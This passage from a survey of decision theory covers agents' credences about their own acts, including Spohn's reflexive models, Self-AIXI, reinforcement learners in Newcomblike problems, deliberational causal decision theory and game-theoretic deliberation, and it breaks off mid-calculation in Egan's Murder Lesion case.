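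Hájek answers that a rational agent need not be certain that she is rational, but this only helps a little. Herrmann points to Frederic Schick's (1979) version of the argument, in which the agent only has to know what rule she will choose by, whether or not it is a good one. If she knows the rule and her own beliefs and desires, she can work out what she will do.

Joyce accepts that the agent is certain of her act when she has finished deliberating, but not before. A student who hasn't yet worked out the values 7 and 4 can reasonably be unsure whether she will study. Joyce and Hájek also reject the second premise. Hájek says that someone who is certain she will choose the red wine can still choose the white. According to Joyce, whether an agent can still choose otherwise depends on where her certainty comes from. If the student is certain that she won't study because her books are locked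 in the library, she really can't study. If she is certain only because she has decided not to study, she can change her decision, and she will then lose her evidence that she won't study.

Herrmann thinks this power to change one's mind has no place in a model of an agent who sees herself as part of nature. If she is certain that she won't use the power, then she believes it will never make any difference. He instead proposes a condition called desirability tracking. Roughly, an agent sees herself as controlling whether A happens if her credence in A would rise as she learned things that made A more desirable. She can meet this condition while she is still unsure what she will do, but once she is certain, she no longer meets it and her deliberation is over. Herrmann accepts that this gives her a weaker kind of agency, with no moment of choice at which she could really have done otherwise.

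His objection is strongest in Jeffrey's evidential theory, where the desirability of an act with credence 0 is undefined. It is weaker against a causal decision theorist. She can still calculate the causal utility of an act she is certain she won't perform, and she needs such values to test whether her decision is ratifiable. She therefore has a reason to side with Joyce that doesn't depend on intuitions about free will.

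Some philosophers allow act credences but require a deliberating agent to treat her acts as evidentially independent of the past. On this view, even an evidential theorist should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz and Ahmed both reject the requirement, but Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, discusses the best argument Ahmed could find for it. The argument is that, for someone who is deliberating, "What will I do?" is the same question as "What should I do?". A gambling addict's history of giving in to temptation is no reason to gamble, so it should have no bearing on whether she will gamble either. Schwarz replies that her history obviously does bear on what she will do when she begins to deliberate. The two questions can differ even at the end of deliberation, because an agent who doubts her own rationality may expect to do something she thinks she shouldn't.

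### Spohn's reflexive decision models

Spohn later allowed agents to have credences about their own acts, and in doing so changed his mind about Newcomb's problem. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) starts from the kind of model he had always used, in which nothing causes the agent's acts. The agent has credences about what will happen given each act, but none about the acts themselves. Facts that her acts don't influence are probabilistically independent of them, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect her choice in Newcomb's problem, and she takes both boxes.

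People often predict their own acts. Spohn, for example, is sure he will brush his teeth tonight. If such an act is under his rational control, he has to predict the decision that will lead to it in order to predict the act. A reflexive decision model therefore adds the decision as a separate item, which consists of the agent's beliefs, desires and intention and causes the act. The agent knows what decision situation she is in and has credences about everything in the model, including her acts. Her decision can also have effects independently of the act, as when her face reveals her intention.

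These side effects matter in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka invented in 1983. A scientist will pay $10,000 to an agent who, by midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and she gets the money even if she doesn't drink. If she leaves the decision until noon, she will have no reason to drink. She can see this tonight, so it seems she can't honestly form the intention. Spohn's solution is to decide firmly before midnight, because that decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is well worth a few hours of illness.

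Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Suppose Mary's decision influences the prediction as well as her act, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Deciding to take only box A then causes an expected gain of $9, and deciding to take both causes an expected gain of $2, so a causal decision theorist should decide to take one box. Eells had instead supposed that some earlier factor influences both the prediction and the decision, and Spohn agrees that Mary should take both boxes in that case. He draws the same distinction for smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, someone with the desire may as well smoke, but if the desire itself causes cancer, she shouldn't have the desire and so shouldn't smoke.

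Spohn then removes the present decision from the reflexive model to get back to an ordinary one. He draws an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction to represent what remains of their common cause, the decision, rather than backwards causation. The ordinary model contains everything that matters to the choice and again has no credences about the present act. Spohn therefore lets the agent have act credences but gives them no influence on what she should do.

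Spohn's account fits the toxin puzzle better than Newcomb's problem, because the scientist in the toxin puzzle explicitly asks for an early decision. In Newcomb's problem, Mary may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along without having thought about it, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

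A two-boxer can also object that an earlier commitment may have influenced the prediction, but Mary's reasoning now can't, and if she reconsiders she will find that taking both boxes still gains her a dollar. Spohn avoids this by defining being decided to include a refusal to reconsider. A two-boxer could agree that when the prediction was made, it was better to be someone who wouldn't reconsider, and still deny that taking one box is the best thing to do now.

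### What the principles require

An agent can assess whether an act is ratifiable without having any credence that she will choose it, because she can just suppose that she has chosen it. She does need credences in the causal situations given each choice. If she has no credence in the choice, she can't calculate these conditional credences by dividing one unconditional credence by another, but she could treat them as basic. However, in Spohn's original models, supposing an act is no evidence about anything that the act doesn't influence, so Johnny's problem wouldn't be unstable and ratifiability would add nothing.

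Weak Desire Reflection still applies to acts the agent has already performed and to other people's acts, such as Rosie's. It no longer applies to Johnny's expectation of how he will value pushing once he has decided, because calculating that expectation requires weighting the possible values by his credence that he will push.

Deliberational causal decision theory can't be stated without act credences, because its equilibria are partly made up of them. But it is compatible with much of what Levi says, because it requires the agent to be unsure what she will do only until her deliberation ends. If she still gives some credence to more than one act at that point, those acts will have equal causal utility, so she isn't giving any credence to an act she regards as irrational.

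### Self-AIXI

Computer scientists have designed artificial agents that predict their own behaviour. The starting point for one of them is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI gives some weight to every computable environment it might be in and updates these weights as it observes more. It then searches through its possible future actions for the plan with the highest expected reward. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define a variant called Self-AIXI, which replaces the search with a learned model of its own policy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and observations. At each step, Self-AIXI does the following:

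1. It holds a weighted mixture of policies, each of which is a hypothesis about how it behaves.
2. For each action open to it now, it estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as the mixture predicts.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimate.
4. It conditionalises on having taken that action, which gives more weight to the policies that predicted it.

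The agent takes an action that it estimates to be at least as good as the average of those the mixture predicted. As the mixture learns to predict these small improvements, the agent bases its next estimates on better future behaviour, so it improves without planning more than one step ahead.

The mixture gives a probability to each action that Self-AIXI might take now, so Self-AIXI has credences about its present act. But it doesn't use them to choose, because the estimates in step 2 rely only on predictions of its later actions, which Levi doesn't object to. Self-AIXI therefore shows that an agent can predict its present act and still choose by maximising expected reward. Johnny's case is different because his credence about his present act changes how good the act looks.

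Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, given certain assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. Another is that the gap between its performance and the best possible isn't much larger after actions it wouldn't normally take. They conjecture that the second assumption holds, apart from some exotic cases. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

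Guaranteeing that an agent's hypotheses about itself include the truth is hard. If programs could always predict their own output, one could write a program that predicts its output and then does the opposite, which is a contradiction. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that gives mutually consistent answers about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. An ordinary computer can approximate some of these oracles ever more closely, but it cannot determine how close its approximation is. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own, which fills one gap in the convergence proof. They note that nobody has shown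 the proof's other condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

Wyeth and colleagues also found that one formula in the original paper would make Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal decision theorist. Under this formula, the agent predicts its later actions using the weights its policies had before it took its present action. They think the formula is probably a mistake, since it is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. In their definition, the agent updates on its present action before predicting later ones, as an evidential decision theorist would.

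The two versions can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it exercises on 90% of days or on 10% of days. It gets a reward of 10 if it exercises both today and tomorrow, and exercising today lowers its utility by 6. With the old weights, it has a 50% chance of exercising tomorrow whatever it does today, so exercising today is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1. If it first updates on exercising today, its credence in the 90% rate rises to 0.9. Its chance of exercising tomorrow is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so exercising today is worth 0.82 × 10 − 6 = 2.2. Not exercising is worth 0, so the agent exercises only under the evidential version.

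*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repeats the criticism that the 2023 proof relies on unjustified assumptions. It avoids those assumptions by making Self-AIXI take a random action a small fraction of the time, and proves that this version eventually performs almost as well as possible. The change also makes the first premise of Levi's argument false for an agent that knows it sometimes acts at random, because such an agent never gives any available action credence 0.

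Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting, so evidence about their own policy can also be evidence about the rest of the world. Newcomb's problem depends on such a connection.

### Learning to choose ratifiable policies

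Many reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards by trial and error, have no model of themselves. A value-based learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied how such learners behave when their rewards depend on their policy as well as on the action they take. In their example, drivers who know that a type of self-driving car is cautious may cut in front of it more often, so caution delays the car more than it would if nobody knew its policy.

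In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner will take one box. One-boxing gives a reward of 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two-boxing gives 5 more in either case. The learner's average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to always take one box, which gives 10. But at any value of p, the learner finds that two-boxing gives 5 more than one-boxing, so it shifts towards two-boxing and ends up with 5.

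Bell and colleagues study learners that keep trying every action, come to choose only the actions with the highest estimated value, and have accurate estimates in the limit. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, meaning that, given that policy, no action would do better than those the learner still takes. If some other action did better, the learner would eventually discover this and change its policy. If a learner stops exploring, the actions it continues to take must still do equally well, but it might settle on one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing pays more.

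These learners have no credences about their own acts and no theory of causation, yet experience leads them to two-box. This result depends on their assigning values to single actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to whole policies usually converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and the agent's later circumstances vary continuously with its policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 0.5. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action it currently rates highest, apart from occasional random choices, so it always strongly favours one city and its policy never converges.

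A softmax learner does better here because its probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates, though it becomes less random over time. The researchers tested it on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy in this version is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which gives both cities an expected value of about 6.67. In simulations, the softmax learner reliably found this policy if its randomness decreased slowly enough.

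Bell and colleagues prove that softmax learners will almost surely never converge in another example, the Repellor Problem. It has three actions, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose them with equal probability. When a learner gets close to that policy, what it learns tends to push it away again.

They suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent chooses actions with the learner's probabilities, a win is worth 1, and a loss is worth −10. In their simulations, epsilon-greedy learners switched between the three actions in longer and longer cycles. Even the share of time the learners spent on each action didn't seem to settle, though the researchers couldn't prove that it never would.

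There can also be several ratifiable policies. Suppose a learner plays against an opponent who follows the same policy, and gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a one-third of the time are all ratifiable. The convergence theorem doesn't exclude the worse policies, just as taking the box with $1 can be ratifiable for Mary even though she could have had $10.

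*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats these failures as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It describes an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems that allows for uncertainty about how its policy affects the environment and judges each policy by the lowest expected reward consistent with its beliefs.

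## Deliberational causal decision theory

In Bell and colleagues' simulations, the softmax learner reached the ratifiable policy for Death in Damascus by trial and error. Arntzenius thinks a rational agent can reach a similar state by deliberating. When Johnny finds that pushing the button looks better, he should become somewhat more confident that he will push it, but not immediately certain. He should then check how this changes the value of pushing, and keep adjusting his credences until he has no reason to change them.

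Brian Skyrms worked out this model of deliberation in his book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). Arntzenius says his presentation is little more than an exposition of Skyrms's work, but he adds an interpretation of where deliberation ends and a rule for cases where it could end in more than one place.

### The procedure

The agent starts with credences about which act she will choose, which Skyrms calls her state of indecision, and with credences about which causal situation she is in. She then does the following:

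1. She calculates the causal utility of each act.
2. She calculates the status quo, which is the average of these utilities weighted by her credence in each act.
3. She shifts credence towards acts that are better than the status quo.
4. She adjusts her credences in the causal situations to match.
5. She repeats these steps until they no longer change any of her credences.

The state she ends in is a deliberational equilibrium.

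Step 3 doesn't specify how far she should shift her credences. Skyrms only requires a rule that "seeks the good", meaning that it raises the credence of an act only if that act is better than the status quo, and raises the total credence of all such acts if there are any. Deliberational causal decision theory imposes both conditions and measures how good an act is by its causal utility.

The natural method for step 4 is to hold fixed the agent's credences conditional on each act. Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath then stays at 0.9 times his credence that he will push. Arntzenius, however, requires only a well-defined rule that leaves the new act credences unchanged, and he thinks of steps 3 and 4 as a single adjustment.

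Skyrms (1992), in *Equilibria and the dynamics of rational deliberation*, argues that an agent should not simply stop after step 1 and do whatever looks best, because the calculation itself can produce relevant information. Once Johnny sees that pushing looks better, he has some evidence that he will push, and therefore some evidence that he is a psychopath. Unless further thought would take too much time or effort, he should use that evidence and calculate again. Skyrms supports this with a generalised version of a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which implies that an agent never expects to do worse by learning something for free before choosing.

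### Johnny's deliberation

One rule that seeks the good comes from a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Let the gain of an act be the amount by which its causal utility exceeds the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't. The rule is

new credence in A = (old credence in A + k × gain of A) / (1 + k × sum of all the gains)

The number k sets the size of the steps. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, writes the rule with an "index of caution" equal to 1/k, so a more cautious agent changes her mind more slowly.

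If q is Johnny's credence that he will push, pushing is worth 10 − 99q, not pushing is worth 0, and the status quo is q × (10 − 99q). He starts with q at about 0.0111. Pushing is then worth 8.9 and the status quo is about 0.1, so the gain of pushing is about 8.8. With k = 0.01, his new credence that he will push is

(0.0111 + 0.0880) / (1 + 0.0880) = 0.0911

Further rounds give these figures:

| Round | Credence that he will push | Credence that he is a psychopath | Causal utility of pushing |
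|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0111 | 0.0100 | 8.90 |
| 1 | 0.0911 | 0.0820 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.0991 | 0.0892 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.1006 | 0.0906 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.1009 | 0.0908 | 0.01 |

Most of the change happens in the first round, because pushing looks very attractive while Johnny is almost sure he won't do it. As he grows more confident that he will push, pushing looks less attractive and the changes get smaller.

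The equilibrium can also be calculated directly. Johnny has no reason to change his credences when pushing and not pushing are worth the same. If x is his credence that he is a psychopath, this requires

−100x + 10(1 − x) = 0

so x = 1/11, or about 0.0909. Since x is 0.9 times his credence that he will push, that credence must be 10/99, or about 0.1010. Arntzenius prints 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psychopath, which is a slip. With those credences pushing would be worth 1, so Johnny would still have a reason to become more confident that he will push. It looks as though Arntzenius took 10/110, which is the correct credence for being a psychopath, and used it as the credence for pushing.

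Johnny reaches the same equilibrium if he starts much more confident that he will push. His credence in pushing falls from 0.5 to 0.418, then 0.369, 0.336, and so on towards 0.101. It approaches equilibrium more slowly from above because the rule lowers his credence in pushing only by raising his credence in not pushing.

If the steps are too large, he never settles. With k = 1, his credence in pushing jumps from 0.011 to 0.899 and drops to 0.012. It then keeps alternating between about 0.898 and 0.0125. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that deliberation in separate steps can oscillate like this, but that plausible further conditions, such as steps that shrink over time, can guarantee that it settles.

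Skyrms also has a continuous version. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) describes the agent's credence in an act as changing at a rate proportional to the difference between that act's utility and the alternative's. For Johnny, the rate is proportional to 10 − 99q, so his credence approaches 10/99 from any starting point, slowing as it gets closer and never quite reaching it. Simulations therefore stop when the remaining gains fall below a small threshold.

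### What an equilibrium looks like

Rules that seek the good can revise an agent's credences about her acts in different ways, but they all have the same possible equilibria. If some act is better than the status quo, the rule must raise her credence in such acts, so she isn't yet in equilibrium. If no act is better, the rule can't raise any credence, and since her credences must add up to 1, it can't lower any either, so she is in equilibrium.

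In equilibrium, then, no act is better than the status quo. Because the status quo is an average, every act that still has some credence must be exactly as good. An act can be worse than the status quo only if the agent gives it credence 0.

An agent who is certain of a single act is in equilibrium only if that act is ratifiable. Mary reaches such an equilibrium in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing is always a dollar better than one-boxing, so it is better than the status quo until she is certain that she will do it. If she starts with a credence of 0.5 in each choice, the value of the status quo falls from 5.5 to 2 by the time she is certain that she will take both boxes. At every stage, her deliberation favours the better act given what she then believes about box A, but the procedure does not make the value of the status quo rise over time.

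The same is true for Johnny. The value of the status quo would be highest, at about 0.25, if his credence in pushing were 5/99, half its equilibrium value. He can't keep that credence, because pushing would then be worth 5 and not pushing 0.

Unequal stakes shift the equilibrium. Khan gives a version of Death in Damascus in which going to Aleppo reduces the man's payoff by 1 unit and the predictions are 99% reliable. The man is in equilibrium when his credence that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.45, which requires a credence of about 0.449 that he will go there himself. Khan prints 0.474, but that doesn't fit the paper's payoffs. An evidential theorist would stay in Damascus and avoid the 1-unit loss.

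Arntzenius also defines deliberational evidential decision theory, which follows the same procedure with evidential utilities. If the agent's credences conditional on her acts stay fixed, so do her evidential utilities, and deliberation only makes her more confident that she will perform the act she preferred at the start. Johnny becomes certain that he won't push, and Mary becomes certain that she will take only box A.

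Jeffrey hoped that evidential and causal decision theory would agree by the end of deliberation. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, proves that no coherent model of deliberation in which the conditional credences change continuously can guarantee this. His example is the Nice Demon, who infallibly predicts an agent's choice and rewards her with 1 unit if she chooses act 1 or 2 units if she chooses act 2. The evidential values of the acts are 1 and 2 throughout deliberation. If the agent starts with credence 0.9 that she will choose act 1, the causal utilities are 0.9 and 0.2. If she ends up certain that she will choose it, they are 1 and 0, so the two theories still rank the acts in opposite orders.

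### Why an equilibrium exists

Johnny's problem has no ratifiable act, so it isn't obvious that deliberation has a stopping point. Arntzenius uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that it does. The update rule is a function that takes one set of credences and returns another. The theorem applies if there are finitely many acts and causal situations and the function is continuous, meaning that small changes in the input credences never cause sudden jumps in the output.

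With finitely many acts and situations, the possible sets of credences form a space that is finite-dimensional, convex and compact. Convex means that every point on the line between two sets of credences is also a set of credences. Compact means that the space is bounded and includes its edges. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous function from such a space to itself maps at least one point to itself. If the function describes how deliberation revises credences, that point is a deliberational equilibrium.

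With only two acts, the reason is easy to see. The rule takes a credence in pushing between 0 and 1 and returns another. It can't lower a credence of 0 or raise a credence of 1. Since the change it makes varies continuously with the credence, it must leave at least one credence unchanged, possibly 0 or 1.

Nash's rule is continuous if the agent adjusts her other credences by keeping her credences conditional on her acts fixed. An equilibrium of that rule is also an equilibrium of every other rule that seeks the good, so the result doesn't depend on how quickly she changes her mind.

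The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that the agent will reach it. With k = 1, for example, Johnny has an equilibrium, but his deliberation cycles forever without reaching it. Armendt adds that with more than two options, a given rule may have no stable equilibrium, meaning one that the agent would return to after a small disturbance.

The continuity condition also excludes some predictors. Suppose Death knows the man's final credence that he will stay in Damascus, and waits there if it is at least 0.5 and in Aleppo otherwise. At 0.5 or above the man prefers Aleppo, and below 0.5 he prefers Damascus, so no credence is an equilibrium. If Death instead chose Damascus with a probability equal to the man's credence in staying, the man would be in equilibrium at 0.5.

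Arntzenius mentions a predictor who pays a large reward only if the agent's final credences in her acts aren't all 0 or 1. Schwarz imagines the reverse, in which Death's sister kills the man if he ends up unsure where he will go. Arntzenius allows predictors who respond to the agent's credences, as long as they respond continuously. He thinks he can plausibly set discontinuous predictors aside, because the laws of our world are probably continuous and no physical system governed by continuous laws could implement such a predictor.

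### Mixed decisions as credences

Game theorists call it a mixed decision when a player does certain acts with certain probabilities, and they often picture the player using a chance device, such as a coin. Arntzenius tentatively proposes instead that an agent's mixed decision is just her credences about her acts at the end of rational deliberation. Johnny's mixed decision is to be about 10% confident that he will push the button and 90% confident that he won't, rather than to spin a wheel that gives him a 10% chance of pushing.

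Arntzenius has two reasons for rejecting the chance device. First, people seldom have a device that they could set to any probability they like and then leave to act for them, and they certainly don't have one in their heads. Second, if Johnny did have one, he would face a different decision problem with infinitely many acts to choose from, because each setting of the device would be an act in its own right.

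Skyrms has further doubts about relying on such devices. The drawbacks of using one might outweigh the benefits, and a demon might predict that the agent will use it, or even predict the outcome. Interpreting the probabilities as credences avoids these difficulties, because Johnny can be unsure what he will do without using a device.

Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, reads Skyrms in a similar way. On this reading, the agent's state of indecision is the best estimate of how likely she would be to perform each act if she had to choose before settling on one. Game theorists have also interpreted mixed decisions as beliefs. Pacuit, in *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games*, quotes Ariel Rubinstein's remark that people are reluctant to believe they decide at random and prefer to be able to give a reason for each act.

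On Arntzenius's view, Johnny's decision is a set of credences. He has no reason to change them when he takes them into account, so his decision no longer undermines itself. Pushing and not pushing are both worth 0 to him, so he doesn't wish he had decided otherwise. This is how the theory is meant to satisfy Piaf's maxim.

Arntzenius admits that the result is "odd, to say the least". His theory evaluates only the credences Johnny has when deliberation ends, not whether he should push the button or how rational pushing it would be. If Johnny has the right credences, the theory gives no grounds for criticizing him, whether or not he then pushes the button. This is a large concession, since most people come to decision theory wanting to know which act to choose. Arntzenius makes it because mixed decisions solve the problem of instability and connect decision theory to game theory, which gives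 him some hope that something close to his proposal is right.

### Choosing among equilibria

The procedure describes someone who starts with one set of credences and works towards another. Arntzenius thinks this is an awkward picture of an ideally rational agent, because such an agent shouldn't have the wrong credences at any stage. He therefore proposes that such an agent is always in equilibrium, and that the step-by-step process is only a "crutch" that helps us see that an equilibrium always exists.

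He can't discard the update rules altogether. An equilibrium is a state that the agent's rules would leave unchanged, so there must be facts about what her rules are, or should be, even if she never uses them. But these facts don't have to include the size of her steps, because every rule that seeks the good has the same equilibria. The important fact is how her credences about the world depend on her credences about her acts.

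Treating the process as a crutch also helps when there are several equilibria. Recall the infallible predictor who rewards Mary with $10 if she takes the left box and $1 if she takes the right. Both choices are ratifiable, and the boxes look equally good to her when her credence in taking the left one is 1/11, so she has three equilibria:

| Credence in taking the left box | Status quo |
|---|---|
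| 1 | 10 |
| 1/11 | about 0.91 |
| 0 | 1 |

A real deliberator who started just above 1/11 would end up certain of the left box, and one who started just below it would end up certain of the right. A slight difference in what Mary initially expected of herself could therefore cost her $9. Arntzenius thinks this would be unfortunate for an ideally rational person. His ideal agent doesn't have to reach her equilibrium from a starting point, so he can add a rule that she is always in an equilibrium with the highest utility. Under this rule, Mary is certain that she will take the left box.

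The rule also deals with Schwarz's traveller, whose only ratifiable act was to go to Homs and be tortured. Schwarz counted indecision between Aleppo and Damascus as unstable because the traveller thought deliberately choosing either city would have given her a better chance of avoiding Dionysos. But Arntzenius compares the acts only with one another and with their average. With credence 0.5 in each city, the traveller values them equally and far above Homs, so her credences are in equilibrium. Certainty that she will go to Homs is also an equilibrium, but it is worth −20, so the rule excludes it.

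Arntzenius doesn't spell out how to measure the utility of an equilibrium. The obvious measure is the status quo, but the traveller's status quo of −0.5 is higher than the utility she expects. She expects −1, because she is sure that Dionysos will find her whichever city she goes to. Both figures are far better than −20, and the choice of measure makes no difference in her case or in Mary's.

For Arntzenius, an ideal agent is already in the best equilibrium, so he can largely ignore how she got there. Anyone who takes the process of deliberation more seriously needs to know which of its details matter. *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory* (2020) identifies decision problems with structural instability, where the description of the problem doesn't determine certain qualitative features of the agent's deliberation.

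### Deliberation in games

In a game, each player's payoff depends on the other players' acts as well as her own. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of decisions, possibly mixed, in which no player could do better by changing only her own. Game theorists have traditionally said that rational players will do their part in a Nash equilibrium, and Arntzenius and Skyrms want to derive this from a theory of individual choice. Each player can treat the others' acts like any other facts she is unsure of and can't influence.

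That idea isn't enough on its own. If the players start with different expectations, each may reach an equilibrium that doesn't fit with anyone else's. Skyrms gets the result by making stronger assumptions:

- All the players start with the same credences about what everyone will do.
- These credences treat the players' acts as uncorrelated.
- Each player uses a rule that seeks the good, and all the players know one another's rules.
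- After each round, each player works through the others' calculations and updates her credences about their acts to match, which Skyrms calls updating by emulation.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The players are then all in deliberational equilibrium if and only if their credences form a Nash equilibrium.

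Because the players share their credences and update them in the same way, Bob's credences about what Ann will do always match Ann's own. In equilibrium, any act to which Ann gives some credence is a best reply to what she expects of Bob, and her expectations match Bob's state of indecision. The same holds for Bob. These are the conditions for a Nash equilibrium, with credences in place of chances. Causal and evidential utilities give the same result here, since the players' own acts give them no evidence about what the others will do.

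Pacuit works through an example in which Ann and Bob each choose a restaurant. Ann prefers Indian food and Bob prefers French, but they both care most about eating together. In each cell, Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Bob chooses Indian | Bob chooses French |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses Indian | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann chooses French | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Ann and Bob start with credence 0.2 that Ann will choose the Indian restaurant and 0.9 that Bob will. The Indian restaurant is then worth 1.8 to Ann and the French one 0.1. For Bob, the Indian restaurant is worth 0.2 and the French one 1.6. If they acted immediately, Ann would go to the Indian restaurant and Bob to the French one, and each would get nothing.

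If Ann and Bob deliberate with an index of caution of 50, the first round raises the credence that Ann will choose Indian to about 0.221 and lowers the credence that Bob will choose it to about 0.878. (Pacuit gives the index as 1, but the printed results fit 50.) As deliberation continues, Ann becomes likely enough to choose Indian that Bob prefers it too, and they both end up choosing it.

The starting credences determine where they eat. If their credence that Bob would choose Indian had been 0.7 instead of 0.9, then with small enough steps they would have ended up at the French restaurant. Arntzenius's rule for choosing the best equilibrium can't replace the starting credences here, because Ann's best equilibrium is the Indian restaurant and Bob's is the French one. If each adopted their own favourite, they would eat apart. Arntzenius acknowledges that the shared starting point and the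 known rules solve this coordination problem. So he relies on the process to coordinate several agents, although he treats it as a crutch for a single agent.

Deliberation sometimes selects a sensible equilibrium. Harper describes a game in which one player threatens to be aggressive if the other defies him, though carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than backing down. The threat works in one Nash equilibrium. But under another of Skyrms's rules, which multiplies the credence in each act by the ratio of its utility to that of the status quo, the other player ends up defying the threatener, who backs down, unless they start out certain that the threatener will be aggressive.

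But the same rule does badly in another of Harper's games. Player 1 can take a sure payoff of 0.6, go left, or go right. If she goes left or right, player 2 guesses which, and he does best by guessing correctly. Going left gives her 1 if he guesses left and 0 if he guesses right. Going right gives her 0.8 if he guesses left and 0.2 if he guesses right.

If the players start with equal credences in all the acts, going left and going right are each worth 0.5 to player 1. She therefore moves towards the sure payoff of 0.6. She keeps dividing her remaining credence equally between left and right, so player 2 never gets a reason to favour either guess. They end up at a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 takes the sure payoff.

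Harper thinks rational players would do better. Going right can't be part of a rational solution, because player 2 would expect it and guess correctly, leaving player 1 with 0.2 when she could have had 0.6. If player 2 has to guess at all, he should therefore conclude that she went left. Player 1 can foresee this, so she should go left and get 1. Harper concludes that the theory needs an account of which starting credences are reasonable. This seems correct, since equal credences are a natural starting point but prevent the players from using this argument.

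The players also learn differently than Johnny does. Johnny's act is evidence about the facts that matter to his choice, but Ann's act isn't evidence about Bob's. If she held her conditional credences fixed, becoming more confident about her own choice wouldn't change what she expects of him. She changes her mind about Bob only by emulating his reasoning. Harper shows that the two methods can conflict. In the game with the threat, two successive rounds of emulation would be consistent with fixed conditional credences only if one of them were 1.2, which is impossible. Arntzenius's theory covers both methods because it requires only some well-defined rule for step 4, so the rule for games needs its own justification.

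*Local interactions and the dynamics of rational deliberation* extends Skyrms's model to settings where players interact with only some of the others. It shows that deliberation can then lead the players towards equilibria that don't match any Nash equilibrium of the underlying game.

Weaker assumptions sometimes yield a weaker kind of equilibrium. In his essay on ratifiability, Skyrms reconstructs an argument by the economist Robert Aumann that doesn't need rounds of deliberation or uncorrelated credences. Suppose each player will receive some private information and then choose an act with the highest expected utility. The players share their starting credences, and it is common knowledge that they will all choose this way. Each player also knows how she would break any ties. Skyrms proves that each player must then be certain that she will choose an act that is ratifiable by her starting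 credences.

The players are therefore in a correlated equilibrium, which means that if someone told a player privately which act she was going to choose, she would have no reason to switch. For example, Ann and Bob are in a correlated equilibrium if they both expect to follow the same coin toss, choosing Indian on heads and French on tails. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because their choices are correlated. To get a Nash equilibrium from Aumann's argument, Skyrms has to add that the players already know what they are going to do.

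## When an agent may act on its present evaluation

Arntzenius's ideal agent is always in deliberational equilibrium, so he doesn't have to say what an agent should do before reaching it. Actual agents usually start out of equilibrium. Causal decision theory ranks the available acts at every stage of their deliberation, but in an unstable problem the ranking may be about to change. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent may act on such a ranking, and whether Egan's cases are counterexamples to causal decision theory depends on the answer.

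### Murder Lesion

Egan (2005), in a draft of *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, assumes that an agent's initial credences settle which act causal decision theory recommends. Under the theory, she should choose the act with the best expected outcome, holding fixed her initial views about what would cause what. In his example, Murder Lesion, a would-be assassin is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. She is a good shot, but she knows that a certain brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, and that most people who shoot have it.

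*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) gives probabilities and payoffs for the assassin's choice. She belongs to a population in which 30% of people have the lesion. Everyone who has it would miss, but 70% of them have the nerve to shoot. People without the lesion always hit their target, but only 10% of them shoot. Killing Alfred is worth 10, because his brother will bring about a golden age. Missing is worth −10, because Alfred will have her tortured. Not shooting is worth 0.

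Her initial credence that she has the lesion is 0.3, so shooting has a causal utility of

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

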